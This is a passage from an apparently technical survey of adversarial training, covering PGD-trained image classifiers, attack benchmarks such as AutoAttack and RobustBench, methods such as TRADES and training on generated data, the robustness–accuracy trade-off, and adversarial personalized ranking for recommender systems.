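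A network that has learned this shortcut has no protection against other attacks. Twenty steps of PGD reduced the accuracy of both FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 networks to 0.0%, slightly below that of the ordinary networks. The wide FGSM-trained network scored 95.1% on FGSM examples made with its own gradients, but only 53.7% on those made with an ordinary wide network's gradients. An FGSM-trained MNIST network likewise scored 92.9% on clean digits, 99.9% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD.

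The problem depends on the perturbation budget ε. When ε is small, the loss is close to linear across the perturbation set, so FGSM finds nearly the same examples as PGD and is a reasonable attack to train on.

### Accuracy under attack

For their main MNIST experiment, Mądry and colleagues used a network with 32 and 64 filters in its two convolutional layers, followed by a layer of 1,024 units. After ordinary training it classified 99.2% of clean test digits correctly, but only 6.4% after FGSM with ε = 0.3. After PGD training, clean accuracy was 98.8%, and accuracy under attack depended on how hard the attacker tried:

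| Attack on the PGD-trained MNIST network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% |

With restarts, an attack succeeds if any of its runs causes an error. Adding restarts to the 40-step attack lowered accuracy by 2.8 points, so the starting point mattered for some digits even though the final losses were similar. A small difference in loss can determine whether an image near the decision boundary is misclassified.

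The main CIFAR-10 result (last row of the earlier table) was 87.3% accuracy on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD on the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class, instead of the cross-entropy. Accuracy under this attack was 94.0% on MNIST after 40 steps and 46.8% on CIFAR-10 after 30, so the attack did no better than ordinary PGD, as the conjecture predicted. They called the CIFAR-10 result significant but "still far from satisfactory".

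### Transferred attacks

Mądry and colleagues attacked the wide PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network with perturbations computed on substitute networks, and the results depended heavily on the substitute. PGD examples from an ordinary network reduced its accuracy to 86.0%, barely below its clean accuracy. Examples from a second network with the same design and PGD training reduced it to 64.2%. A realistic estimate of black-box robustness therefore has to allow for an attacker who can copy the defence too. On MNIST, the strongest transferred attack reduced accuracy to 95.4%.

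PGD training and extra width both made attacks harder to transfer between networks. When Mądry and colleagues attacked one ordinary wide network with seven-step PGD examples from another, accuracy fell to 0.0%. Between two PGD-trained networks, it fell to 57.7% at standard width and 64.2% at ten times the width. They also found that the gradients of separately trained networks became less similar in direction as capacity grew and the training attack became stronger, which made a substitute network less useful to an attacker.

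### Outside the training budget

Both networks were at least as accurate at smaller budgets as at the one used in training. At larger budgets, accuracy fell gradually for the CIFAR-10 network but abruptly for the MNIST network. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, combined many attacks and measured the MNIST network's accuracy as 88% at ε = 0.3 and 50% at about 0.34.

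Mądry and colleagues found a likely cause in the first layer of the MNIST network. Training had left only 3 of its 32 filters in use, each with a single non-zero weight. These filters output zero for pixels below a threshold and a rising value above it. MNIST pixels are mostly pure black (0) or pure white (1), and the network had learned a defence tuned to the largest pixel change allowed in training, 0.3. If the threshold is 0.35, for example, adding 0.3 to a black pixel doesn't change the filter's output, but adding 0.4 does.

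The MNIST result is partly due to the dataset. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that an ordinary network becomes similarly robust if every pixel is first rounded to black or white. In tests by Schott and colleagues, such a network also fell to 50% accuracy at 0.34, but it kept only 64% at 0.3, compared with 88% for the PGD-trained network. When Mądry and colleagues built thresholds and other learned features into a network by hand, PGD fooled it on every test image. Rounding explains much of the robustness on MNIST but not all of it, and it does not provide similar robustness on colour photographs.

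The choice of budget can also change which defence looks best. Schott and colleagues built a classifier that compares each image with a learned model of every digit. One version kept 77% accuracy at ε = 0.3, less than the PGD-trained network, but would have been much more accurate than that network at 0.35.

The MNIST network was also vulnerable to other kinds of change. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* describes an attack that rotates a digit by 20° and then applies repeated FGSM steps, which evades both the PGD-trained network and the one that rounds its pixels. Schott and colleagues started from random noise and produced unrecognisable images that the PGD-trained network classified as digits with at least 90% confidence.

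### The L2 claim

In an earlier version of their paper, Mądry and colleagues wrote that the MNIST network also had significant resistance to L2 perturbations, with good accuracy even at an L2 budget of 4.5. Changes that large can confuse a human reader. The researchers had tested the network with PGD, which relies on gradients. A threshold filter has zero gradient for every pixel below the threshold, so the attack failed for the same reason as with defensive distillation.

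Schott and colleagues used the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's final answer. It starts with an image the network already misclassifies and moves it step by step towards the original, keeping it misclassified. The median L2 change needed to cause a misclassification was 1.4, whereas Mądry and colleagues had reported more than 5. With L2 changes limited to 1.5, the network's accuracy was 88% under a gradient-based attack and 37% under the Boundary Attack.

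Mądry and colleagues corrected the claim in the final version of their paper. They added a test with the Boundary Attack and wrote that PGD had greatly overestimated the L2 robustness, but maintained that the network was still more robust to L2 changes than an ordinary one. Results from Schott and colleagues support this, though the advantage in distance is small. With all L2 attacks combined, the median change was 1.4 for the PGD-trained network and 1.1 for an ordinary one. At a budget of 1.5, the PGD-trained network had an accuracy of 35%, compared with 8% for the ordinary one.

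PGD training made the network easier to fool with attacks that change only a few pixels by any amount. Changing 4 pixels fooled it on half the digits, while the ordinary network required 9. With 12 pixels, the attack fooled the PGD-trained network on every digit, while the ordinary network still classified 19% correctly.

### The public challenges

In the summer of 2017 Mądry and colleagues published their training code and challenged other researchers to attack one MNIST and one CIFAR-10 network whose weights they kept secret. Within the L∞ perturbation limits used in training, the best black-box entry in the *mnist challenge* (2017) used AdvGAN, a neural network that generates adversarial examples, and reduced accuracy to 92.76%. In the *cifar10 challenge* (2017), the organisers' own black-box attack was the most effective, reducing accuracy to 63.39%.

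Madry et al. released the weights that autumn and winter, which made white-box attacks on the networks possible. The released networks were separately trained copies of those in the paper, so their initial figures differ slightly.

| White-box test of the released networks | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' PGD, 2017 | 89.62% | 47.04% |
| PGD with many more steps and restarts | 88.21% | 44.51% |
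| AutoAttack (Croce and Hein) | 88.50% | 44.04% |
| PGD with varied outputs at the start (Tashiro and colleagues) | 88.13% | 44.00% |

The lowest accuracy on the MNIST leaderboard is 88.00%, from August 2021, eight months before the organisers stopped accepting entries. Over almost four years, attacks had added errors on 162 of the 10,000 test digits. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by about 3 points. All of these accuracies are upper bounds on how the models would do under the strongest possible attack.

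The conjecture held up fairly well on these two networks. Ordinary PGD came within about half a percentage point of the best result on each, but it needed far more computation than Mądry and colleagues had used. Reaching the MNIST figure of 88.21%, which Tashiro and colleagues cite from earlier work, took up to 1.8 million steps per image, compared with 2,000 for the strongest attack in the original paper.

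On MNIST, a black-box attack was stronger than attacks that use gradients, contrary to expectation. The Square Attack, part of AutoAttack, makes random changes to an image and keeps those that help, using the network's output scores but no gradients. With 5,000 queries per image, it reduced the MNIST network's accuracy to 88.56%, while both versions of APGD, with full access to the gradients, reduced it only to 90.57%. On CIFAR-10, the Square Attack was much weaker than the gradient attacks, leaving accuracy at 53.10%. The difference is consistent with the threshold filters hiding gradients only on MNIST.

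Few other defences of the period did so well when retested. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recent papers, including these two. Accuracy fell more than 10 points below the published figure for 13 of them, and more than 30 points for 8. Several defences whose developers had claimed record robustness were considerably weaker than the 2017 networks.

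## Image classifiers after 2017 and the cost of robustness

Most later work kept the min-max formula but changed other parts of the method, such as the loss, the attack used in training or the supply of images. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 45.8% under PGD in 2017 to about 75% under a stronger set of attacks. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose, but it is still below that of the best ordinary networks, and researchers disagree about whether this gap is unavoidable.

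### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Before 2020 each group chose and tuned its own attacks, so a defence could score well because the attack was weak. AutoAttack removes most of that choice by running four attacks with fixed settings. An image counts as robust only if none of them causes an error.

Two of AutoAttack's four attacks are versions of APGD. One raises the cross-entropy, and the other raises the difference of logits ratio, which Croce and Hein designed. For a correctly classified image, this ratio equals −(z₁ − z₂)/(z₁ − z₃), where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the network's three highest raw scores in descending order. Scores of 5, 3 and 1 give −0.5, and so do scores of 500, 300 and 100. Inflated scores, which had stopped gradient attacks on defensive distillation, therefore don't change the ratio. In the standard version of AutoAttack, the second APGD attack uses a slightly altered ratio to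 target one wrong class after another.

The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change to an image that changes the classifier's prediction. It treats the boundary between two classes as flat near the current image, moves the image to that boundary, and repeats. The fourth, the Square Attack, uses no gradients.

The drops of more than 10 points described above were the worst cases. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 models and, as Talluri notes, measured a lower accuracy than the published one for all but one.

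Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) then built RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It has separate rankings for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). The organisers admit only networks that AutoAttack can test fairly. A network must always give the same output for the same image, have usable gradients, and run no optimisation procedure while it classifies.

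A fixed set of attacks does not adapt to the defence it is testing. Talluri reports that a later attack, Margin Decomposition, found more errors than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. Each ranking also covers only one kind of perturbation budget. The broader MultiRobustBench tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths, and in the worst case they did worse than random guessing. RobustBench scores are therefore good for comparing networks within one perturbation set, but they do not reliably predict how those networks would do outside it.

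Below, robust accuracy means accuracy under AutoAttack, with ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and ε = 4/255 on ImageNet, unless stated otherwise.

### TRADES

PGD training uses only attacked images, so a single loss has to serve both accuracy and robustness. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) splits the errors of an attacked network into two groups. The first consists of images the network misclassifies before any attack. The second consists of images it classifies correctly at first, but which lie so close to a class boundary that an allowed perturbation can push them across. The paper's CIFAR-10 network misclassified about 15% of the clean images, and AutoAttack caused errors on a further 32%, leaving a robust accuracy of about 53%.

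Their method, TRADES, gives each group its own term:

min over θ of E [ L(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ ∈ S of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) ) ].

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. In the second, f(x) is the set of class probabilities the network predicts, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and equals zero when they match. The number β sets the weight of the second term.

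Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 on the original image and 0.6 on the attacked one. The ordinary loss is 0.223 and the divergence between the two outputs is 0.092. The total is 0.315 with β = 1 and 0.772 with β = 6, the setting Zhang and colleagues preferred for CIFAR-10. With β = 6, most of the total comes from the divergence. The attack in TRADES searches for the perturbation that changes the output most, without using the label, so the divergence term can also use unlabelled images.

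TRADES gives a modest gain in robustness over PGD training when everything else is equal. Wang and colleagues trained the same wide network three times with each method. PGD training gave 87.5% clean and 51.0% robust accuracy, and TRADES gave 85.4% and 51.9%. On CIFAR-100, with a smaller network, TRADES was slightly worse on both measures.

Raising β beyond a certain point can lower both clean and robust accuracy. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues varied β while training a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and compares every patch with every other. Raising β from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 93.1%, while robust accuracy peaked at 71.3% with β = 3 and then fell to 70.7%. Talluri reports that Li and colleagues found in 2025 that certain combinations of β, batch size and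 learning rate hide the network's gradients, which makes a TRADES network look more robust than it is.

### Single-step training and its sudden failure

PGD training is slow because every attack step requires a gradient calculation. In *Fast Is Better than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) went back to FGSM, which had given no protection against PGD on CIFAR-10 in 2017. They made the small change of starting from a random point in each image's perturbation set, before taking a single step of length 1.25ε and projecting the result back into the set. Combined with other ways of speeding up training, this produced a CIFAR-10 network with 45% accuracy under PGD in 6 minutes, whereas an earlier fast method had needed 10 hours.

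In some runs, accuracy under PGD rose for many passes through the data, then dropped to about zero within a single pass, while accuracy under the one-step attack stayed high. Wong and colleagues called this catastrophic overfitting, because the network had fitted itself to one weak attack. These networks resembled the FGSM-trained networks of 2017, but had been robust shortly before. As a precaution, Wong and colleagues periodically ran PGD on a few training images and stopped training as soon as accuracy under it fell.

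Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, showed that the random start mainly shortens the average perturbation, and that the collapse returns at larger budgets. To check whether the loss was still nearly linear, as a one-step attack requires, they compared the gradient at the image with the gradient at a random point nearby. The two gradients point in similar directions in a network that has not collapsed, but become almost unrelated at the collapse.

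Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty of one minus the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The penalty is 0 when the gradients are parallel and 1 when they are at right angles, so training keeps the loss surface close to flat. GradAlign prevented the collapse at the budgets they tested, but it requires the gradient of a gradient, which uses up part of the time that single-step training saves.

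### Robust overfitting

Training against a strong attack has a problem that develops more slowly, the robust overfitting that Robey and colleagues saw in their PGD network. In ordinary training, a network that already fits its training images perfectly often keeps improving on new ones, so researchers were used to training for as long as they could. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, found that in adversarial training this habit lowers robust accuracy on test images. That accuracy typically peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of the parameter steps, and then falls while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising.

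The remedy is to hold some images back from training, measure robust accuracy on them after every pass, and keep the parameters from the best pass. Rice and colleagues found that with this early stopping, plain PGD training matched nearly all the improvements that other groups had published since 2017, including TRADES. Those groups had often stopped their own runs early and compared the result with a PGD network trained to the end. Much of the apparent progress therefore came from differences in when training was stopped.

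Later recipes usually add two techniques that each reduce the decline: weight averaging, which replaces the final parameters with their average over recent training steps, and label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence in the correct class.

### Training images from diffusion models

Early stopping limits the damage but doesn't address the likely cause, a shortage of training images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) added images made by a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into an image by removing the noise in small steps. The diffusion model was trained only on those 50,000 images. Robust accuracy reached about 66%. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) raised this to 70.69% with a newer diffusion model, and Peng and colleagues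 (2023) reached 71.07% by redesigning the network's layers. These were the top two RobustBench entries of 2023.

Wu and colleagues measured how much the generated images contribute. They drew on a pool of 50 million and varied the share of them in the training mix of a vision transformer:

| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
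| 20% | 91.3% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

They did not use early stopping, so robust overfitting probably accounts for part of the poor result in the first row. Vision transformers also need more data than most networks. Even so, the network trained only on generated pictures did almost as well as the best mixture. The generated pictures seem to supply variety, so that the classifier never trains on the same picture often enough to memorise it. The diffusion model cannot add facts about horses or ships that were absent from the original photographs.

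### How far scale can go

If more images and larger networks improve robustness, enough of both might solve the problem. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tried to predict how much would be needed. They used TRADES with a ten-step attack to train eight networks, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. The images came from seven versions of the generator and varied in quality, which they measured by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real pictures. FID ranged from 35.5 for the worst set to 1.65 for the best.

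They then fitted formulas to the results. The simplest with a term for data quality is

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. Here β is an exponent, unrelated to the β in TRADES. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that remains however large both become, and the quality of the images affects both B and E. Fitted on some of the generators, the formula also predicted the results for two that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out.

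With good images, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate. According to the formula, ten times the computing power should go to a network about 3.0 times as large and 3.3 times as many images. The record holder of early 2023 was too large for its training data. With the same computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million and reached 71.59% robust accuracy, almost a point better. With far more computation and 500 million training samples, their largest network reached 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy.

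The same formula predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Getting close to that limit would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of the time. The record network had used a little over 10²¹, so the prediction extrapolates by nearly nine orders of magnitude. It also assumes wide convolutional networks trained with present methods. Little can be inferred from it about what a better method could do, but it is a strong reason not to wait for bigger machines.

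To find out what the last 10% consists of, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified them. The people averaged about 64% accuracy and did clearly better on the same images before the attack. If the people and GPT-4 had also correctly classified all 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46% for the people and 85.31% for GPT-4.

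The team judged 727 of the pictures invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people made the same wrong choice, for example because a horse had come to look like another animal. Without the invalid pictures, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

The predicted ceiling nearly matches the human score, which is suggestive, but the two numbers measure different things. The attack was designed to fool the network, not the people. The human score also depends on which network was used to produce the pictures, and it comes from three researchers. The finding about invalid pictures is better supported, and it undermines an assumption behind the benchmark. The min-max formula keeps the original label for every allowed perturbation, but on pictures of 32 × 32 pixels a budget of 8/255 is sometimes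 enough to change what the picture shows.

### The best published scores

Two later results are higher. Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a large vision transformer for 10,000 passes and reached 74.97% robust and 95.76% clean accuracy. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reports 75.28% robust accuracy, the highest CIFAR-10 figure published by late 2026. It does no new adversarial training, but adds an operation to the 73.71% network before each activation function, the simple non-linear steps between layers. For every channel of internal signals, the operation compares a value with the channel's average over the training images and outputs the average if the difference is below a threshold. With an average of 2.0 and a threshold of 0.2, for example, 1.9 and 2.1 both become 2.0, so a perturbation that only moves the signal between those values has no effect.

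This record should be treated with care because the gradient is zero inside the flattened range, which Amini and colleagues give as their reason for adding the operation only after training. The threshold filters in the 2017 MNIST network had the same property, and gradient attacks overestimated that network's robustness. AutoAttack includes the Square Attack partly for such cases, but it was not designed against this defence. Sources from 2026 also disagree about the ranking. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the MeanSparse network as the most robust on RobustBench, while *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) puts the network of Bartoldson and colleagues first.

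The uncertainty is larger on ImageNet. The record robust accuracy in October 2022 was 38.61%, according to *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022). Amini and colleagues report 62.12%, up from 59.56% before they added their operation. But *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) lists the same network at 58.92%, which would mean the operation brought no gain. Either way, robust accuracy on ImageNet rose by about 20 points in two years, under a budget half the size of the one for CIFAR-10.

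### Why robustness might cost accuracy

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) constructed a problem in which no classifier can be both robust and accurate. A single strong feature equals the label, +1 or −1, in, for example, 95% of cases and has the opposite sign in the rest. There are also, say, 10,000 weak features, each equal to 0.03 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. One weak feature predicts the label barely better than chance. Averaging all of them reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01, a third of the signal, so the average has the right sign in more than 99.8% of cases.

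An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can move each weak feature from +0.03 to −0.03 times the label. The average of the weak features then indicates the wrong label more than 99.8% of the time. The strong feature barely changes, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right in 95% of cases with or without the attack.

To beat 95% on clean data, a classifier has to follow the weak features when they contradict the strong one. The attacker creates the same contradiction, and the classifier cannot tell the attacked cases from the genuine ones. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if the strong feature is right with probability p and the clean error is at most δ, robust accuracy is at most δp/(1 − p). In this example, where p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. The limit applies to every possible classifier, so extra training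 data would not help.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested whether photographs contain such weak features. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation. To isolate the features that are useful but not robust, they perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until an ordinary network classified it as a randomly chosen class, then relabelled it as that class. To a person, the pictures would look mislabelled, such as a dog marked "ship". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on normal, correctly labelled photographs.

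The network got 63.3% right, where guessing would give 10%. In a harder version, the new label was always the next class in the list, so relying on anything visible in the picture would lead to a wrong answer, yet the network still got 43.7% right. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that people do not notice but that help identify objects in real photographs. This explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks, because separately trained networks learn the same patterns. It also explains why adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images, since it forces a network to give up predictive information.

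The account does not explain every adversarial example. In a published reply, Nakkiran (2019) constructed perturbations that fool a network without containing such patterns, and a new network trained on them learned nothing that helped it classify real test images. Some adversarial examples may therefore be faults in the network that training could remove without any loss of accuracy.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) had given a different reason in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. In their model, an accurate and robust classifier exists but takes more examples to find. Each of the two classes is a cloud of points scattered randomly around a centre, and the centres are mirror images of each other. Wang and colleagues, who build on this model, note that a single example can be enough to learn an accurate classifier.

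A classifier trained on one example can be accurate on ordinary inputs but fail under attack. Suppose each point has 10,000 coordinates, with class averages of +1 and −1 in every coordinate and noise with a standard deviation of 5. A classifier that uses a single training example as its weights gives new positive points an average score of about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so it is right more than 99.9% of the time. But its weights are mostly noise, and their absolute values add up to about 40,700. An attacker with ε = 0.3 can lower the score by 0.3 times that sum, or about 12,200, which reduces accuracy to roughly 20%. Averaging 25 examples reduces the sum to about 11,700, so the attacker can lower the score by only about 3,500 and the classifier is almost always right. For a suitable level of noise, Schmidt and colleagues proved that the number of examples any learning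 method needs for robustness grows at least in proportion to √d/log d, where d is the number of coordinates.

### Replies that the conflict is avoidable

If the theory of Tsipras and colleagues holds for photographs, better robustness should lower clean accuracy however many images there are. If the shortage of data matters more, extra images should raise both. The experiment with generated images supports the second theory, since clean accuracy rose by 17 points and robust accuracy rose too. Tsipras and colleagues had also noticed that adversarial training can improve clean accuracy when there are very few training images, much as researchers later reported for recommenders.

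The extra images do not need labels. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) used an ordinary classifier to label new images and then trained on them. They proved that this closes the gap in the model of Schmidt and colleagues, because the noise averages out even when the labels are imperfect.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distances between images of different classes. In CIFAR-10, the closest pair of training images from different classes is about 0.21 apart in the L∞ norm, nearly seven times the usual perturbation budget of 0.031. The perturbation sets around images of different classes therefore do not overlap, and a classifier that gives every point near an image that image's label would be both accurate and robust on the dataset. This proves that such a classifier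 exists, but not that training on 50,000 images can find one that works on new images. People would also sometimes disagree with its labels, since the same sets contain the invalid images that Bartoldson and colleagues found.

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, attribute the conflict between robustness and accuracy to the way robustness is usually defined. The usual definition requires the same output throughout the perturbation set. But if an altered picture looks a little less like a horse, the correct probability of "horse" should fall a little. They therefore compare the network's output on an altered picture with the correct probabilities for that picture, instead of those for the original. Under this definition, a network that gave the correct probabilities for every picture would be both the most accurate and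 the most robust.

These replies show that the conflict in the two-feature problem does not apply to all data, though they do not show that anyone has avoided it in practice.

### The size of the cost

Papers on robust networks usually compare them with other robust networks, so the loss of clean accuracy is easy to overlook. Bunzel calculated it for the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, which date from 2018 to 2024, and compared each with ordinary networks. The last three columns give average shortfalls in clean accuracy, in percentage points:

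| Benchmark and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Behind the best ordinary network | Behind a similar ordinary network | Ten most robust, behind the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 13.1 |

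Comparing robust models with the best ordinary network exaggerates the accuracy lost to robustness. On ImageNet, the best ordinary network is CoCa, which reached 91.0% after training on billions of outside images, whereas 29 of the 30 robust models used no extra data. Comparing each robust model with an ordinary network of similar design is fairer but approximate. Bunzel found an ordinary network of exactly the same design for only 90 of the models and used a related one for 94 more. With exact matches alone, the gap is 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. The ordinary networks were also trained by standard recipes, without the millions of generated images used to train many of the strongest robust models, so the gap could be wider if both had the same data.

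Robust models lose less clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) than they once did. The average clean accuracy of new robust models on ImageNet rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024. On CIFAR-10, the vision transformer of Wu and colleagues has 95.76% clean accuracy, slightly higher than that of the ordinary wide network of 2017. But ordinary networks have improved too, and the best reach 99.5%.

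Wang and colleagues tried in 2026 to narrow the gap by changing how training treats difficult images. They picked out training images so close to a class boundary that an attack with a tenth of the usual budget fools the network. Weakening the perturbations on these images improved clean accuracy and hardly changed robust accuracy, while weakening them on the other images destroyed much of the robustness. They concluded that full-strength attacks on the borderline images only make the boundary more complicated.

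Their method, RAAT, therefore uses a smaller budget for borderline images. It also makes two altered copies of each picture, for instance by cropping, attacks both and blends the results. The network is trained so that its output on this blend matches the same blend of its outputs on the two unattacked copies. Compared with PGD training on CIFAR-10, RAAT raised a small network's clean accuracy from 82.9% to 83.7% and its robust accuracy from 46.7% to 47.9%. A wide network gained 0.05 points in clean accuracy and 0.8 in robust accuracy. Improving both at once is unusual, but the gains are small beside a gap of 7 or 8 points.

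*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a module that learns to weaken the internal signals an attacker exploits. In a small CIFAR-10 network, the module raised robust accuracy from 44.3% to 47.3%, while clean accuracy fell only from 85.0% to 84.4%. Under 20 steps of PGD, the gain appeared about three times as large, from 49.1% to 58.7%, so testing with PGD alone would have greatly overstated the benefit.

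## Adversarial Personalized Ranking and the perturbation of embeddings

Adversarial Personalized Ranking (APR), which He and colleagues introduced in 2018, applies adversarial training to recommender systems. It keeps the min-max form but perturbs the embeddings, the vectors that represent users and items inside the model. APR improved ordinary recommendations, whereas adversarial training usually makes image classifiers less accurate on ordinary images.

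### Matrix factorisation

He and colleagues tested APR on matrix factorisation, a simple and widely used recommender. The model gives each user u a vector p_u and each item i a vector q_i, both with K numbers. The predicted interest of the user in the item is the dot product of the two vectors:

ŷ(u, i) = p_u · q_i = p_u1 q_i1 + p_u2 q_i2 + … + p_uK q_iK.

If the first number in a film's vector measured how funny the film is, and the first number in a user's vector measured how much the user likes comedy, large values in both would raise the score. But the numbers are set by training and rarely have such a clear meaning. To make recommendations, the program scores every item the user has not yet tried and ranks them by score.

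Matrix factorization is named after the table, or matrix, of all users against all items, which the model approximates by the product of two much smaller tables. For Gowalla, a social network whose users check in at places, the full table has 2.8 billion cells. With embeddings of size K = 64, the two smaller tables contain only 6.8 million numbers.

### The BPR loss

Most recommenders learn from implicit feedback such as clicks and purchases, which records only what people chose. A missing click may mean that the user disliked the item or never saw it. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012) point out in *BPR* that if a model is trained to output 1 for chosen items and 0 for all others, and is flexible enough to fit those targets exactly, it would give 0 to every item it is later supposed to rank.

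Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR) trains on comparisons instead. Each training example is a triple (u, i, j), in which user u has chosen item i but not item j, and BPR assumes that the user prefers i. The model's probability for that preference is σ(ŷ(u, i) − ŷ(u, j)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The loss is

L_BPR(Θ) = Σ −ln σ( ŷ(u, i) − ŷ(u, j) ) + c‖Θ‖².

The sum runs over the triples, Θ stands for all the embeddings, and the last term, with weight c, is an ordinary penalty on large parameters. A triple adds about 0.05 to the sum if its score gap is 3 in the right direction, 0.69 if the gap is zero, and 3.05 if the gap is 3 in the wrong direction.

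This is the logistic loss of the linear classifier in the earlier example, with the score gap in place of the margin. BPR therefore trains a two-class classifier to predict which of two items the user prefers. An attacker who raises the loss on one triple always moves the two items towards the wrong order, so the mismatch that Robey and colleagues found with three or more classes does not arise.

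Gowalla yields about 65 billion triples, far too many to go through, so Rendle and colleagues draw them at random and adjust the parameters after each one.

### Hit ratio and NDCG

To test a recommender, He and colleagues withheld one interaction per user from the training data and checked where the trained model ranked that item among the items the user had not tried. The hit ratio at 100, or HR@100, is the share of users whose withheld item appears in the top 100.

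Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) also accounts for the hidden item's position in the list. *Item Recommendation from Implicit Feedback* (Rendle, 2021) gives a general formula. With one hidden item per user, an item at rank r scores 1/log₂(r + 1) if it makes the list and 0 otherwise, and NDCG is the average over users. An item scores 1 at rank 1, 0.5 at rank 3 and 0.15 at rank 100.

It matters whether the right item is in a list of 100, even though a customer wouldn't read a list that long, because many commercial systems first use a fast model like this one to pick a few hundred candidates and then use another model to order them.

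### Why He and colleagues perturbed embeddings

User and item ID numbers cannot change by a small amount, so He and colleagues perturbed the model's parameters instead. They reasoned that small changes to the parameters of a robust model should not greatly alter its recommendations.

"Adversarial Personalized Ranking for Recommendation" first tested how perturbing the embeddings affects a model trained with BPR. On Gowalla, adding a random perturbation of length 0.4 to every embedding lowered NDCG by 1.6%, while perturbations of the same length chosen to raise the BPR loss lowered it by 21.2%. The gap is unsurprising in 64 dimensions, where only about an eighth of a random vector's length typically lies along the gradient.

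Adversarial perturbations of length 1 cut NDCG by 55.4%, although the share of training pairs in the right order fell by only about 5%. A fall that small can still push the right item off the list, because if an extra 5% of Gowalla's 52,400 items overtake it, it drops by about 2,600 places.

He et al. took this sensitivity as a sign that the model had overfitted its training data, but the attack alone does not show this. Goodfellow et al. had shown that any model built on sums of many terms is sensitive to small changes that all push the sum in the same direction, however well the model generalises. The change in the rankings after APR training is better evidence of overfitting.

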